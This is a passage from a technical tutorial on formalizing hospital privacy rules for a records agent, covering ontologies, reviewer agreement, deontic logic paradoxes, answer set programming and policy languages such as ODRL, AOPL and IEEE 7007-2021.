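The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one". So a psychotherapy note is a note that a mental health professional wrote, records a counseling conversation, and is kept in a separate file. If the hospital's system holds all these facts about document 88, the reasoner concludes that it is a psychotherapy note even though nobody labeled it as one, and rule 4 takes effect.

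A sufficient condition can also let in too much. A therapist's note that mixes the conversation with session times and test results would qualify as a whole, although the federal definition excludes those two items, so the drafters would have to deal with them separately. Under the filing condition, a clerk who moves the note into the main record takes it out of the class, and so out of rule 4. That follows the federal definition, but the hospital should know that a filing mistake can change what the agent may release. Where the data cannot support a sufficient condition, the drafters should keep the necessary one and leave classification to a person or another program, whose errors at run time are a separate problem.

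Beginners often confuse a subclass with a part. A discharge letter is a kind of health information, while a medication list is a part of a discharge letter. A ban on a class automatically applies to its subclasses, but not to its parts or to wholes that contain it. If Dr Pinto asks for Holm's complete file during an emergency, rule 3 releases it because the file is health information. The file is not itself a psychotherapy note, so rule 4, read literally, does not apply, and note 417 is released with the file. The ontology therefore needs a *contains* relation, and rule 4 has to cover anything that contains a psychotherapy note. Declaring every part of health information to be health information would be too broad, because it would make even the hospital's letterhead confidential.

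Declaring two classes disjoint means that nothing can belong to both. For example, making Insurer and HospitalStaff disjoint would expose the earlier mistake in which a reasoner classified the insurer as hospital staff. Drafters tend to overuse disjointness. Making Bill and HealthInformation disjoint would be wrong because a bill can list a diagnosis, and making Patient and Clinician disjoint would be wrong because a nurse can be admitted as a patient. Disjointness is safe only where no real case could belong to both classes, and the disputed pile is a good place to look for counterexamples.

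Borrowing a class from an existing vocabulary raises a similar choice. Rintamäki and Pandit wanted to reuse a popular privacy vocabulary whose class DataSubject means a person whose data is processed, with categories such as adults, minors and tourists. The AI Act concerns people whom an AI system affects, who may not be the same people. Rintamäki and Pandit could widen DataSubject to cover both groups, which would keep the familiar name but change its meaning, or create a parent class, HumanSubject, and move the categories there. The second option seems cleaner because a rule about data processing would still apply only to people whose data is processed.

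Defining terms by measurable quantities can settle many arguments about borderline cases. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, recommend linking terms to directly observable things. Speed is a good term for a traffic rule because an instrument can measure it. "Driving" is worse, since a driver waiting at a red light has a speed of zero, and someone asleep in a parked car may have the engine running for the air conditioning. The paper also considers a rule that limits drivers to 35 km/h in an industrial area when it rains. A GPS receiver can supply the location and a speed sensor the speed, but somebody has to judge whether a slowly swirling mist counts as rain. The logic treats "it rains" as either true or false and guarantees what follows from that value, but not that the value is correct.

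The hospital's threshold of ten for ward statistics works the same way. It treats a table showing nine patients with hepatitis as health information but not a table showing ten, although the tenth patient hardly protects the other nine. The advantage of a fixed number is that any two reviewers will agree on how to classify a table, provided the drafters specify whether to count patients or visits. The drafters should also expect the threshold to miss some cases. Tables showing 30 patients on Monday and 31 on Tuesday both meet it, but together they may reveal the diagnosis of whoever arrived on Tuesday.

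### What a badly drawn class does to rule 1

If the drafters, out of caution, define health information as any file with information about a person, rule 1 will cover a surgeon's conference biography, a supplier's phone number and the booking for a patient's taxi home. The agent will refuse to send any of these outside the hospital. To get around this, staff will use rule 2 and ask every patient to sign a blanket consent form at admission. That form will also allow the agent to release the patient's medical record, so the overly cautious definition will leave the hospital with less protection than before.

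A missing subclass, by contrast, can cause either a leak or a dangerous refusal, depending on rules that somebody else wrote. If the hospital begins lending out home heart monitors and its software stores the readings as DeviceLog, a class that nobody has connected to HealthInformation, rule 1 does not apply to the readings. As with a record type missing from a flat list, a general permission to send device logs to manufacturers would release them, and default-deny without such a permission would withhold them. But default-deny would also withhold them from Dr Pinto in an emergency, because rule 3 releases only health information.

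Placing all of DeviceLog under HealthInformation would also be wrong, because the elevators have device logs too. The drafters need a narrower class, HeartMonitorReading, with both DeviceLog and HealthInformation as parents. The ban and the manufacturer's permission then both apply to it, so the hospital also needs a way to rank them. A reasoner would not flag the overly broad class or the missing one, because neither makes the ontology inconsistent. The hospital is more likely to find these errors by testing the ontology on the clear inclusions and exclusions.

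### Testing whether reviewers agree

A definition that its authors understand may still mean different things to other people. To check for this, the hospital gives a nurse and a billing clerk the written entry for health information and the same 100 documents. Each sorts the documents without consulting the other.

| | Clerk includes | Clerk excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse includes | 40 | 10 |
| Nurse excludes | 10 | 40 |

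They agree on 80 of the 100 documents, so observed agreement is 0.8. Some of that would happen by luck. Each reviewer included half of the documents, so two people sorting at random at those rates would both include a document 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and both exclude one equally often. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

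κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 documents, 0.6 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. Kappa also depends on the mix of documents. If the reviewers had agreed on 80 inclusions and no exclusions, and each had included 10 documents that the other excluded, observed agreement would still be 0.8. But each would have included 90 documents, so chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would fall slightly below zero. A sample made up almost entirely of medical records therefore shows very little about whether people can find the boundary.

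Kappa also barely changes with the direction of the disagreement. If the nurse had included all 20 disputed documents and the clerk none, kappa would be about 0.62, almost the same as before. That pattern would mean the nurse consistently reads the definition more broadly, which one added sentence might fix, whereas an even split suggests several smaller problems.

The hospital shouldn't settle the 20 disputed documents by tossing a coin, and it certainly shouldn't drop them from the sample. The reviewers should meet, explain each choice, and sort the disputes by cause. They might find this:

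- Three were slips, which they correct.
- Five lacked a fact. A letter to "M. Holm" might concern a patient or a visitor, and the two reviewers guessed differently. Someone has to look up the fact, and the definition can stay as it is.
- Eight came from unclear wording, such as whether "care" includes a visit from the hospital chaplain. The drafters amend the scope note.
- Four were real disagreements about what the hospital ought to protect. These go to the privacy officer, who decides and records the reason and the dissent.

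The hospital then repeats the test with new documents, because the drafters have just fitted the definition to the old ones. New reviewers would be better too, because the nurse and the clerk remember a conversation that later readers of the definition will not have heard. In the meantime, the agent can treat the four disputed kinds of document as health information when someone outside the hospital asks for them, and pass urgent requests to a person.

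### Open texture

Some of the 20 will come back however often the drafters rewrite the entry. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this feature of language open texture, and his standard example is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. As Caputo recounts it, the rule obviously keeps out cars and motorcycles, but it is less obvious whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates, baby strollers or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because each new definition contains words with unclear cases of their own.

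Hart answered that a word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful cases. An official simply applies the rule in the core, but has to use discretion in the penumbra and may consider the rule's purpose there. If the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, cars are banned, bicycles might be, and tricycles are allowed.

Another familiar case, an ambulance coming for someone with a heart attack, seems different. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but people doubt whether the ban should apply to it. The caterer's lunch order had the same structure. Drafters who separate the two kinds of case can leave the ambulance case to whoever writes the exceptions and spend their time on the truck.

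One reply to Hart's problem is to settle doubtful cases one at a time and follow the earlier decisions. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes a precise version by the philosopher John Horty. He argues that this method doesn't need a settled core, only the way past decisions ranked the reasons on each side. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, although people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. A motorized scooter is dangerous for the same reason, so a later court must call it a vehicle. The court must not call a child's tricycle a vehicle, because recreation is the only reason that applies. It can decide the ambulance case either way, because no court has weighed an emergency function before, and its decision extends the ranking.

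The privacy committee could classify meal orders in this way. It has already ruled that a diabetic meal order is health information because it reveals a diagnosis, even though it is a catering document. An order for a patient on a kidney diet also reveals a diagnosis, so the committee must classify it as health information too. A plain vegetarian order is only a catering document, so the committee must not classify it as health information. A halal order reveals the patient's religion, which nobody has considered yet, so the committee may decide either way.

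Heydari and Leowald expect the undecided zone to shrink as precedents accumulate. That is plausible for lunches but less so for a hospital that keeps buying new kinds of device, since each can introduce a reason that nobody has ranked. The method also needs someone to identify the reasons in each case, which can be as doubtful as the original question. For example, a gluten-free order may reflect celiac disease in one patient and a dietary trend in another. Still, a list of decided cases with reasons is more useful to the next committee than a longer definition, and it takes very little effort to keep.

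Another reply is to leave some terms to people. Joosten and Montoya García think that software should have no discretionary powers. The law gives officials discretion so that they will consider each case individually. A programmer could write the patterns in their decisions down as rules, but applying those rules automatically would prevent officials from doing so. Lawyers call this fettering. In the hospital's ontology, "needs" could be left undefined, with a named role to decide it, much as the British nationality program left the "good character" condition for someone else to judge.

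Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, offers a way to choose which terms to reserve. Drawing on the organizational theorist Karl Weick, Li separates uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where they have the same information but interpret it differently. More data can resolve uncertainty but not equivocality. The letter to M. Holm was a case of uncertainty, and the four real disagreements were cases of equivocality. Li also argues that tasks involving equivocality will continue to resist automation however good models become. That is a strong claim to base on social theory, and a good model might well predict the privacy officer's rulings already. Even so, correctly predicting the officer's decision does not give the model the officer's authority to make it.

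Logic is still useful around a term that is reserved for people to judge. For open-textured questions, Heydari and Leowald propose that a program check that an argument covers every required step and that each conclusion follows from the steps before it, while leaving the premises open to dispute. When an insurer requests Holm's discharge letter, a nurse judges which pages the insurer needs. The program can check that the nurse has authority to judge, that the nurse gave a reason for each page, that none of the pages contains a psychotherapy note, and that Holm's consent covers this insurer. A lazy nurse could pass by typing "needed" on every line, but the program is very good at detecting forgotten steps, which are a common source of mistakes among careful people.

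### IEEE 7007-2021

The hospital would not have to start from nothing. IEEE, an engineering association that also publishes technical standards, has issued an ontology of ethical terms for robots and automated systems under the name IEEE 7007-2021. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, who helped to write it, describe five parts:

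| Part | What it defines |
|---|---|
| Top-level ontology | General categories that the other parts use, such as agents, situations, processes and plans |
| Norms and ethical principles | Norms, ethical theories, the plans that agents choose under them, and dilemmas in which norms conflict |
| Data privacy and protection | Personal data, consent, access policies, and the organizations that control or process data |
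| Transparency and accountability | Explanations, the audience for each one, and the data behind it |
| Ethical violation management | Violations, whoever detects them, and the grounds for holding someone responsible |

The definitions are axioms in first-order logic, which is more expressive than OWL. Houghtaling and colleagues therefore describe their OWL translation as approximate.

The standard defines what a norm is but contains no specific prohibitions, so users add their own norms. Houghtaling and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. They add subclasses for the robot, its plans and the areas at risk, and then two norms: the team must send emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and it must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. When the destination of an evacuation has the property "unsafe", a rule activates the prohibition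 and marks the evacuation as disabled.

The records agent could use parts of this standard. Its consent relation links three things, as competency question 4 requires. In Houghtaling and colleagues' example, John consents to share a PDF of his medical record with a particular hospital. The class of personal data needs more care because it covers any digital file that encodes information about someone, with health data as one subclass. If the hospital attached rule 1 to personal data instead of health data, the class would be too broad, which is the same problem that stopped the taxis.

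Agreeing on the standard took more than four years. IEEE approved the project in May 2017, its board approved the finished standard in September 2021, and the standard was published that November (IEEE, 2021). The members were spread around the world and devised their own working method, which Olszewska, Houghtaling and colleagues (2019) describe in *Robotic standard development life cycle in action* as middle-out, iterative, collaborative and incremental. Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021) report in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* that the global community scrutinized the draft in 2021, before the final approval. Under IEEE's published procedures (IEEE, 2019), a balloting group votes on each proposed standard, with or without comments, in as many rounds as needed.

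There is much less evidence that anyone uses the resulting standard. The working group won an IEEE award for it, and IEEE RAS's *RAS Standard receives IEEE-SA Emerging Technology Award!* lists possible uses, such as teaching ethical design or building it into a robot. Houghtaling and colleagues expected better validation once developers had deployed applications.

The clearest case of adoption is a research design for robots that help stroke patients exercise at home. *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, which Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti presented at a workshop in December 2025, takes its basic categories for norms, plans, explanations and responsibility from the standard. In one scenario, a caregiver plans a session that requires video, and the program finds no consent to video, blocks the session and explains why. The scenarios are illustrations rather than trials with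 patients, and Borboni and colleagues say that real-world applications of such legal ontologies are rare. Standards are often neglected. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, stress that standards are voluntary unless a regulation demands them, and Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that regulators never use many of them. IEEE has, however, authorized the group that wrote the standard to write a companion standard on AI risks.

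### Whose agreement counts

The IEEE process is formally open, but taking part requires years of unpaid work and enough formal logic to read the axioms. IEEE's rules for working groups (2024) give anyone with an interest the right to state a position and have the group consider it, and anyone directly harmed by the result may appeal. No single interest may dominate. Houghtaling and colleagues describe the outcome as a consensus among a diverse community of stakeholders. Two of the paper's eleven authors are lawyers, and the others come from engineering and computing. The full working group was larger, but it probably included few care home residents.

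Definitions can settle moral questions. The standard's axioms rule out holding an autonomous system responsible for a violation when it acts alone. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that responsibility belongs to the people who designed and deployed the system, because the system has no legal personality and cannot tell right from wrong. A hospital would probably want the same answer for its records agent. But philosophers still dispute this position, and a hospital that adopts the standard's vocabulary also adopts the position, perhaps without anyone noticing.

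The hospital's own committee has a similar weakness if it consists of staff. Patients bear most of the harm when the definition of health information is too narrow, and they know things that staff may not, such as which clinic's name on an envelope would cause trouble at home. Most patients could say whether a particular envelope should be sent, even if few will want to debate an axiom.

Caputo supports this approach by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can agree on a particular case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. For example, two patients might agree that the clinic's name should be kept off the envelope, one because of the stigma and the other because the hospital shouldn't reveal anyone's appointments. Caputo suggests that a language model could generate such cases for people to judge whenever they vote on a principle. Nobody has tested the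 proposal, and Caputo admits that it would not help much with disputes that really are about higher values.

Voting also has limits. Caputo criticizes an Anthropic experiment in which members of the public chose principles for a model by majority vote, because substantial minorities disagreed with the principles that won. If 90 of 100 patients don't mind a reminder that names the HIV clinic, the other ten may be the ones who attend it. When a definition protects people from exposure, the committee should ask who the narrow version would harm and give their objections more weight than a vote would. This is hard to write into a voting rule, which is one reason to have a person make the final decision.

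Agreement also does not make a definition correct. The nurse and the clerk could reach a kappa of 1 by making the same mistake, and if federal law counts a document as protected, agreeing that it isn't would be no defense. Prestes and colleagues quote a similar caution from the IEEE standard, which says that privacy law changes quickly and varies from place to place, that no standard can guarantee consistency with all of it, and that users must keep up with it themselves. People may never reach lasting agreement on some words. Li cites the philosopher W.B. Gallie, who held that people permanently and legitimately dispute the correct use of concepts such as fairness and justice. A committee that finds "fair" in a draft rule would do better to replace the word with the specific things it wants done.

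Even a perfect definition doesn't settle what the rule should be. Everyone in the building may accept that a diabetic lunch order is health information and still disagree about whether to forbid the agent from sending it to the caterer.

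## Writing prohibitions, permissions and obligations

Suppose the privacy committee settles the argument about the diabetic lunch by allowing the agent to send the order to the caterer. That could mean that the agent may send it, that it must send it whenever a patient orders lunch, or only that nobody has forbidden it. A clerk would know which was meant from the context, but a program behaves differently in each case, so the hospital has to choose one meaning and write it down.

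### The deontic operators

Deontic logic, the logic of norms, has an operator for each choice. The usual letters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, are O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. If p stands for "the agent sends note 417 to the insurer" and ¬ means "not", O is enough to define the other two:

- F p means O¬p: an act is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory.
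- P p means ¬O¬p: an act is permitted when it is not forbidden.

An act that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional.

Standard deontic logic is a tidier version of von Wright's system. It adds three principles to ordinary logic, where → means "if … then":

1. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If the agent must log this letter if it sends it, and it must send it, then it must log it.
2. Op → ¬O¬p. Doing something and not doing it are never both obligatory.
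3. Every logical truth is obligatory. For example, the agent must either send the letter or not send it. Few people defend this principle for its own sake, but it simplifies the mathematics.

The logic leaves out Op → p, under which everything obligatory would actually happen and nobody could break a rule.

These formulas are usually interpreted in terms of all the ways the day could go, which logicians call possible worlds. If the insurer asks for note 417, the agent can send it or withhold it, and can tell Vera Holm about the request or keep quiet, so there are four possible worlds. Rule 1 excludes the two in which the agent sends the note, and the other two are acceptable, or "ideal". An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. The agent withholds the note in both acceptable worlds, so withholding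 is obligatory. It tells Holm in only one of them, so telling her is optional. If the actual world is one of the unacceptable ones, the agent has broken a rule.

The second principle holds because the semantics requires at least one acceptable world. If the hospital orders the agent to answer every insurer within a day and also never to write to insurers, no world is acceptable once an insurer writes in. The logic then yields a contradiction and doesn't determine which rule to follow. Rules in real rule books conflict fairly often, so practical languages add priorities.

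Some consequences of the logic look odd. If the agent must send Holm's discharge letter to her family doctor, then it must also send the letter or delete it, because it does one or the other on every day that it sends the letter. An agent that deletes the letter still breaks the original duty, so the derived duty is harmless as long as the program checks both. But a planner that received only the derived duty could fulfill it by deleting the letter.

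### Permission and silence

Standard deontic logic treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, but in a real rule book, explicitly permitting an action differs from not mentioning it. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses AOPL, a policy language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008. AOPL separates actions that the policy explicitly permits, actions that it explicitly prohibits, and "underspecified" actions, for which neither conclusion follows. A default-deny engine refuses underspecified actions, while a default-allow engine lets them through.

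| Status of the action | Example | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly permitted | Sending the lunch order to the caterer | Allow | Allow |
| Explicitly prohibited | Sending note 417 to the insurer | Refuse | Refuse |
| No rule applies | Sending the canteen menu to a newspaper | Refuse | Allow |

Under default-deny, the hospital should still write rule 1, even though the engine would refuse to send health information without it. If somebody later lets the agent email partner clinics, the written ban limits that permission, whereas the default would no longer apply. Under default-allow, explicit permissions show that somebody considered the case, even where the engine would allow the action anyway.

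AOPL also separates permission from obligation more than its users may expect, because it has no built-in link between "not permitted to do it" and "obliged not to do it". A policy can therefore oblige the agent to send a letter and deny it permission to send the same letter, and the program will derive both. Tummala and Inclezan give two extra rules that make the two forms of prohibition equivalent. A hospital that uses AOPL should probably add these rules from the start.

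### The parts of a norm

"Health information must not leave the hospital" is a clear enough sentence for a poster. A program needs several details that the sentence omits. With some invented details filled in, rule 1 looks like this:

| Part | Question | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Must, may or must not? | Must not |
| Bearer | Whose conduct? | The records agent and any program it starts |
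| Action | Doing what? | Disclosing, by sending a document, showing it or quoting from it |
| Object | To what? | Anything that is health information or contains it |
| Condition | In what circumstances? | The recipient is outside the hospital |
| Time limit | From when until when? | From the agent's first day, with no end date |
| Source | On whose authority? | The hospital's privacy policy, section 2, which applies the federal privacy regulation |
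| Consequence of breach | What happens next? | The agent reports the disclosure to the privacy officer within an hour |

Sentences on posters often omit the bearer, so readers can't tell whether the rule covers a nurse, the agent or the company that services the printers. Rules for groups can also be ambiguous. "Clinicians must confirm the new policy by Friday" doesn't specify whether one confirmation is enough or every clinician must confirm. Published interpretations of ODRL, the World Wide Web Consortium's rights language, differ on this. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) counts an obligation as fulfilled when one of the people it covers fulfills it, while an earlier interpretation requires all of them to do so. If every clinician must confirm, the hospital should write "each clinician".

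A prohibition usually applies at every moment, so an agent can break it at any time. An obligation to do something once, such as reporting a breach, needs a deadline, because without one the agent can keep postponing the action without ever violating the obligation.

*Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) works through a sample contract in which a supplier must replace damaged goods within three working days of hearing about them. If the supplier misses that deadline, it must refund the buyer and pay a $1,000 penalty. In two sentences, the clause specifies the bearer, action, object, trigger, deadline and consequence.

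In AOPL, the core of rule 1 fits on one line:

r1(D, R): normally ¬permitted(send(D, R)) if health_information(D), outside(R)

D is any document, R is any recipient, and r1 is the rule's label. "Normally" marks a defeasible rule, one that allows exceptions such as rules 2 and 3. The line has no place for the bearer, because an AOPL policy governs a single agent. It also has no place for the source, so the hospital would have to record that separately under the same label. Otherwise, the privacy officer won't know which document to check when somebody challenges the rule.

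### Duties that arise from a breach

Standard deontic logic cannot adequately represent duties like the one in the last row of the table. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with the example of a man who ought to help his neighbors and ought to tell them that he is coming, but ought not to tell them if he isn't going. In a hospital version of the example, let d mean "the agent discloses note 417 to the insurer" and r mean "the agent files a breach report".

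1. The agent must not disclose the note: O¬d.
2. If it does not disclose the note, it must not file a report, because a false alarm would frighten Holm for nothing: O(¬d → ¬r).
3. If it discloses the note, it must file a report: d → Or.
4. It discloses the note: d.

All four statements could easily be true at once. But statements 1 and 2 give O¬r by the first principle of the logic, and statements 3 and 4 give Or. The agent must report and must not report, which the second principle rules out. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program could also derive any other duty, such as a duty to send the insurer every file.

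The two conditional duties differ in form because O covers the whole conditional in statement 2 but only the second half in statement 3. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but causes other problems.

If O covers the whole conditional in both, statement 3 becomes O(d → r), which already follows from statement 1. The agent never discloses the note in an acceptable world, so "if it discloses, it reports" is trivially true there, as is "if it discloses, it hides the evidence". No duty to report follows when the agent does disclose the note.

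If O covers only the second half in both, statement 2 becomes ¬d → O¬r. In ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. The agent has disclosed the note, so statement 2 now follows from statement 4. The program derives the duty to report, which may be good enough for running an agent from day to day. But this encoding is a poor record of what the hospital decided, because after a breach the opposite of statement 2 also follows.

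The duties concerning note 417 can be separated by time. Until noon the agent must not disclose the note, and after noon it must report that it did. This approach fails when the duties concern things that exist at the same time. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, by Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), repeats an example from the literature in which there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign if there are no dogs, and there ought to be a sign if there are. If somebody has a dog, the duty to have no dogs and the duty to have a sign apply at the same time, so they can't be separated in this way.

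### Dyadic deontic logic

Logicians now almost all agree that the standard logic cannot express a duty like statement 3. Dyadic deontic logic adds an operator with two places, O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given p. Instead of dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, it ranks them. In the usual semantics, O(q | p) is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. The hospital might rank its four possible days like this:

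| Rank | Note disclosed? | Report filed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes, a false alarm |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |

The best day has no disclosure, so disclosing is forbidden. Among the days without a disclosure, the better one has no report, which gives O(¬r | ¬d). Among the days with a disclosure, the better one has a report, which gives O(r | d). The rules are now consistent, and none is redundant. Swapping the last two rows would reverse the duty to report a disclosure without changing the other rules.

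Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning*, tested Chisholm's example with Leo-III, an automatic theorem prover. Leo-III found the version in standard deontic logic inconsistent and drew consistent conclusions from the dyadic version. The first result is slightly surprising, because their translation puts the obligation operator O on the second half of both conditionals, which should make it consistent. Presumably the prover treated "he does not go" as true in every world, including the acceptable ones. The same error could occur when a hospital loads its incident log into such a tool, so the hospital should enter each breach as a fact about the actual world only.

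The dyadic operator does not settle when a conditional duty becomes unconditional. Under factual detachment, the duty applies once its condition is true, so an agent that disclosed the note must report. Under deontic detachment, the duty applies once its condition is obligatory, so an agent that ought not to disclose the note ought not to report. Accepting both without restriction reintroduces the contradiction. Factual detachment is the useful rule for an agent that has to act after a breach.

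Factual detachment has its own problem, which the philosopher James Forrester illustrated with the rule that a murderer ought to murder gently. Suppose the hospital writes "if the agent discloses a note to an insurer, it must do so over an encrypted line". The agent discloses note 417, so it has a duty to disclose the note over an encrypted line. It can't do that without disclosing the note, and in standard deontic logic whatever a duty logically requires is also a duty, so the agent has a duty to disclose the note. The hospital can avoid this by writing the rule as a second prohibition, on sending anything over an unencrypted line.

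Steen and Fuenmayor note that no known system solves all the paradoxes of deontic logic. The hospital only needs a system that handles the patterns in its own rules, and the pattern it is most likely to meet is duties that apply after a rule has been broken.

### The same problem in answer set programming

Answer set programming, or ASP, is a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for answer sets. Each answer set is a consistent collection of conclusions that satisfies every rule and describes one way things could be. Gupta and colleagues write obligations as constraints, which reject unwanted answer sets but never add a conclusion. Adapted to the hospital, their solution takes four lines:

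```
disclosed :- not -disclosed, not disclosed.
:- -disclosed, not -reported.
:- disclosed, not reported.
disclosed.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a line that starts with it rules out any answer set in which the rest of the line holds. "-disclosed" means the agent did not disclose the note, while "not disclosed" means only that the program cannot show the agent disclosed it.

The first line is the ban. If the program can show neither that the agent disclosed the note nor that it didn't, this line would make "disclosed" true precisely because nothing shows that it is. That is a contradiction, so the solver rejects the answer set. The fourth line records the breach, which makes "disclosed" true independently of the first line. The first line then no longer applies, and the third line requires a report. The only remaining answer set contains a disclosure and a report.

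This is much shorter than the dyadic logic and runs on existing software, but the ban is rather weak. If the hospital deletes the fourth line and lets the solver choose what happens, two answer sets remain, one with neither a disclosure nor a report and one with both. Nothing ranks the first above the second, so a planner could decide to disclose the note and report itself. The program is therefore better suited to auditing what has already happened than to deciding what to do. Gupta and colleagues also show how to name the suspended ban so that the name appears in the answer set, and the hospital could use it to trigger an alarm.

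Their treatment of permission is less convincing. They translate "p is permitted" into a constraint that rejects every answer set in which p is definitely false. If an agent is permitted to send the lunch order, this constraint would reject the answer set for any day on which the agent definitely did not send it.

Lam and Hashmi join duties into a chain with the sign ⊗, which means roughly "and failing that". In their sample contract, a customer must pay within seven days, failing that pay with 5% interest, and failing that pay with 6.5% interest. Their method expands the chain into separate rules, and each later rule applies only if the earlier duty existed and the customer broke it. For the hospital, the chain would be O¬d ⊗ Or. The program keeps the breach in its reasoning and still derives the duty to report.

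### Four policy languages

The hospital is unlikely to write its rules in bare logic. Four languages that it might use differ quite a lot in what they can express:

| Language | Norms | Formal semantics | Class reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODRL | Permissions, prohibitions and obligations, with duties attached to permissions, remedies and consequences | In August 2025, an official draft in ordinary language. Salas and colleagues supply a mathematical one | A rule can test an item's class. Permissions pass to narrower actions, but for prohibitions this is unsettled |
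| Rei | Permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations | OWL for the classes, with rules that work out the verdict | Yes, so a ban on a class covers its subclasses |
| AOPL | Permissions and their denials, duties to act or refrain, strict and defeasible rules, and preferences between rules | A translation into ASP | Nothing special, but the author can add subclass rules to the description of the domain |
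| LegalRuleML | Obligations, permissions, prohibitions, rights, definitions, penalties and reparations | None, by design. The user chooses a logic | Definitions can state that one thing counts as another, and the chosen logic determines what follows |

LegalRuleML is a format for storing and exchanging legal rules, so its lack of a semantics is less of a defect than it sounds. It records each rule's source, dates and jurisdiction, which the other three mostly leave to the user. The hospital could keep its official version in LegalRuleML and translate it into whatever its engine runs. Lam and Hashmi translate it into a defeasible logic, and Steen and Fuenmayor into standard or dyadic deontic logic. The drawback is that the same file can produce different duties in different engines, as Chisholm's example did.

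For the records agent, class reasoning probably matters most, because rule 1 depends on it. That favors Rei, which Joshi and colleagues used for their ban on reading protected health information. ODRL makes more sense for documents sent to partner organizations, because organizations that share datasets already use it to state conditions.

### ODRL: no permission, no action

Salas and colleagues evaluate an ODRL policy against a list of events, each with a time, an action, an actor and so on. Events break the policy in any of three cases:

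- an event matches no permission;
- an event matches a prohibition;
- an obligation matches no event.

The first condition amounts to default-deny. Suppose the policy permits the agent to send discharge letters to Holm's family doctor, forbids it to send psychotherapy notes, and obliges it to send an activity log to the privacy officer by midnight. The agent sends a discharge letter to the family doctor, the canteen menu to a newspaper, and the activity log to the privacy officer before midnight. The letter is permitted. The menu and the log are both violations because no permission covers them, even though sending the log fulfills the obligation. A policy author therefore has to add a matching permission to every obligation. This step is easy to forget, but it can expose a real conflict. If the hospital must report breaches to an outside regulator and a report names the patient, the report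 is also health information and needs its own permission.

Missing data is fairly safe under this semantics. When the event list doesn't give a document's type, every condition on the type counts as false. If document 88 has no listed type but may be a psychotherapy note, the ban on psychotherapy notes would not apply to it. No permission that names a document type would apply either, so sending it would still be a violation. If an author adds a permission for everything to get default-allow, sending document 88 would no longer break any rule.

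A permission cannot override a prohibition in this semantics, so the hospital could not write rule 1 as a ban and rule 2 as a permission that lifts it. It would have to leave rule 1 to the default, write rules 2 and 3 as permissions, and build rule 4 into the conditions of rule 3.

An author can attach a remedy to a prohibition, such as reporting the disclosure, and the policy then counts as broken only if no remedy follows. The disclosure must still match some permission, because otherwise the first condition would make it a violation regardless of the remedy. A prohibition with a remedy is therefore closer to a permission to disclose on condition that the disclosure is reported. The report can come a year later unless the author adds a deadline, and a single report can cover ten disclosures unless the rule ties each report to one disclosure. This seems reasonable for an overdue library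 book, but for note 417 the hospital should use a plain prohibition and check for the report separately.

### Penalties in AOPL

Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL so that an agent can weigh breaking a rule against reaching its goal. The policy's writer assigns penalty points to a rule, which the agent incurs each time it breaks that rule. In ordinary mode, the planner looks for a plan that minimizes points first and time second. In emergency mode, it minimizes time first and points second. The person in control of the agent sets the mode.

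They tested this on a simulated self-driving car, scoring each violation from one to three points by its seriousness. On one route, the ordinary plan took 67 units of time and broke no rules. The emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 points for entering a street marked "Do not enter" and breaking the speed limit on every stretch. In emergencies, an earlier version of the system ignored the rules altogether and chose the plan with the fewest steps, so it did not distinguish small violations from grave ones.

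A strict rule in AOPL has no exceptions, but the agent can still break it and incur penalty points. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies AOPL to nurse scheduling in a hospital, where a strict rule forbids understaffing any shift. The penalty for breaking it is five points plus one for each missing nurse, while the penalty for breaking a nurse's preference about shifts or days off is three. If the program simply adds up the points, it will leave a shift one nurse short (six points) rather than override three preferences (nine points). This choice follows from the point values, though nobody wrote it down as a decision and the head of nursing might not agree with it.

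The logician Alan Anderson had defined an obligation decades earlier as something whose omission necessarily brings a sanction. Under that definition, an act either incurs the sanction or doesn't, whereas penalty points can be added and compared, so other considerations can outweigh any prohibition with a finite number of points.

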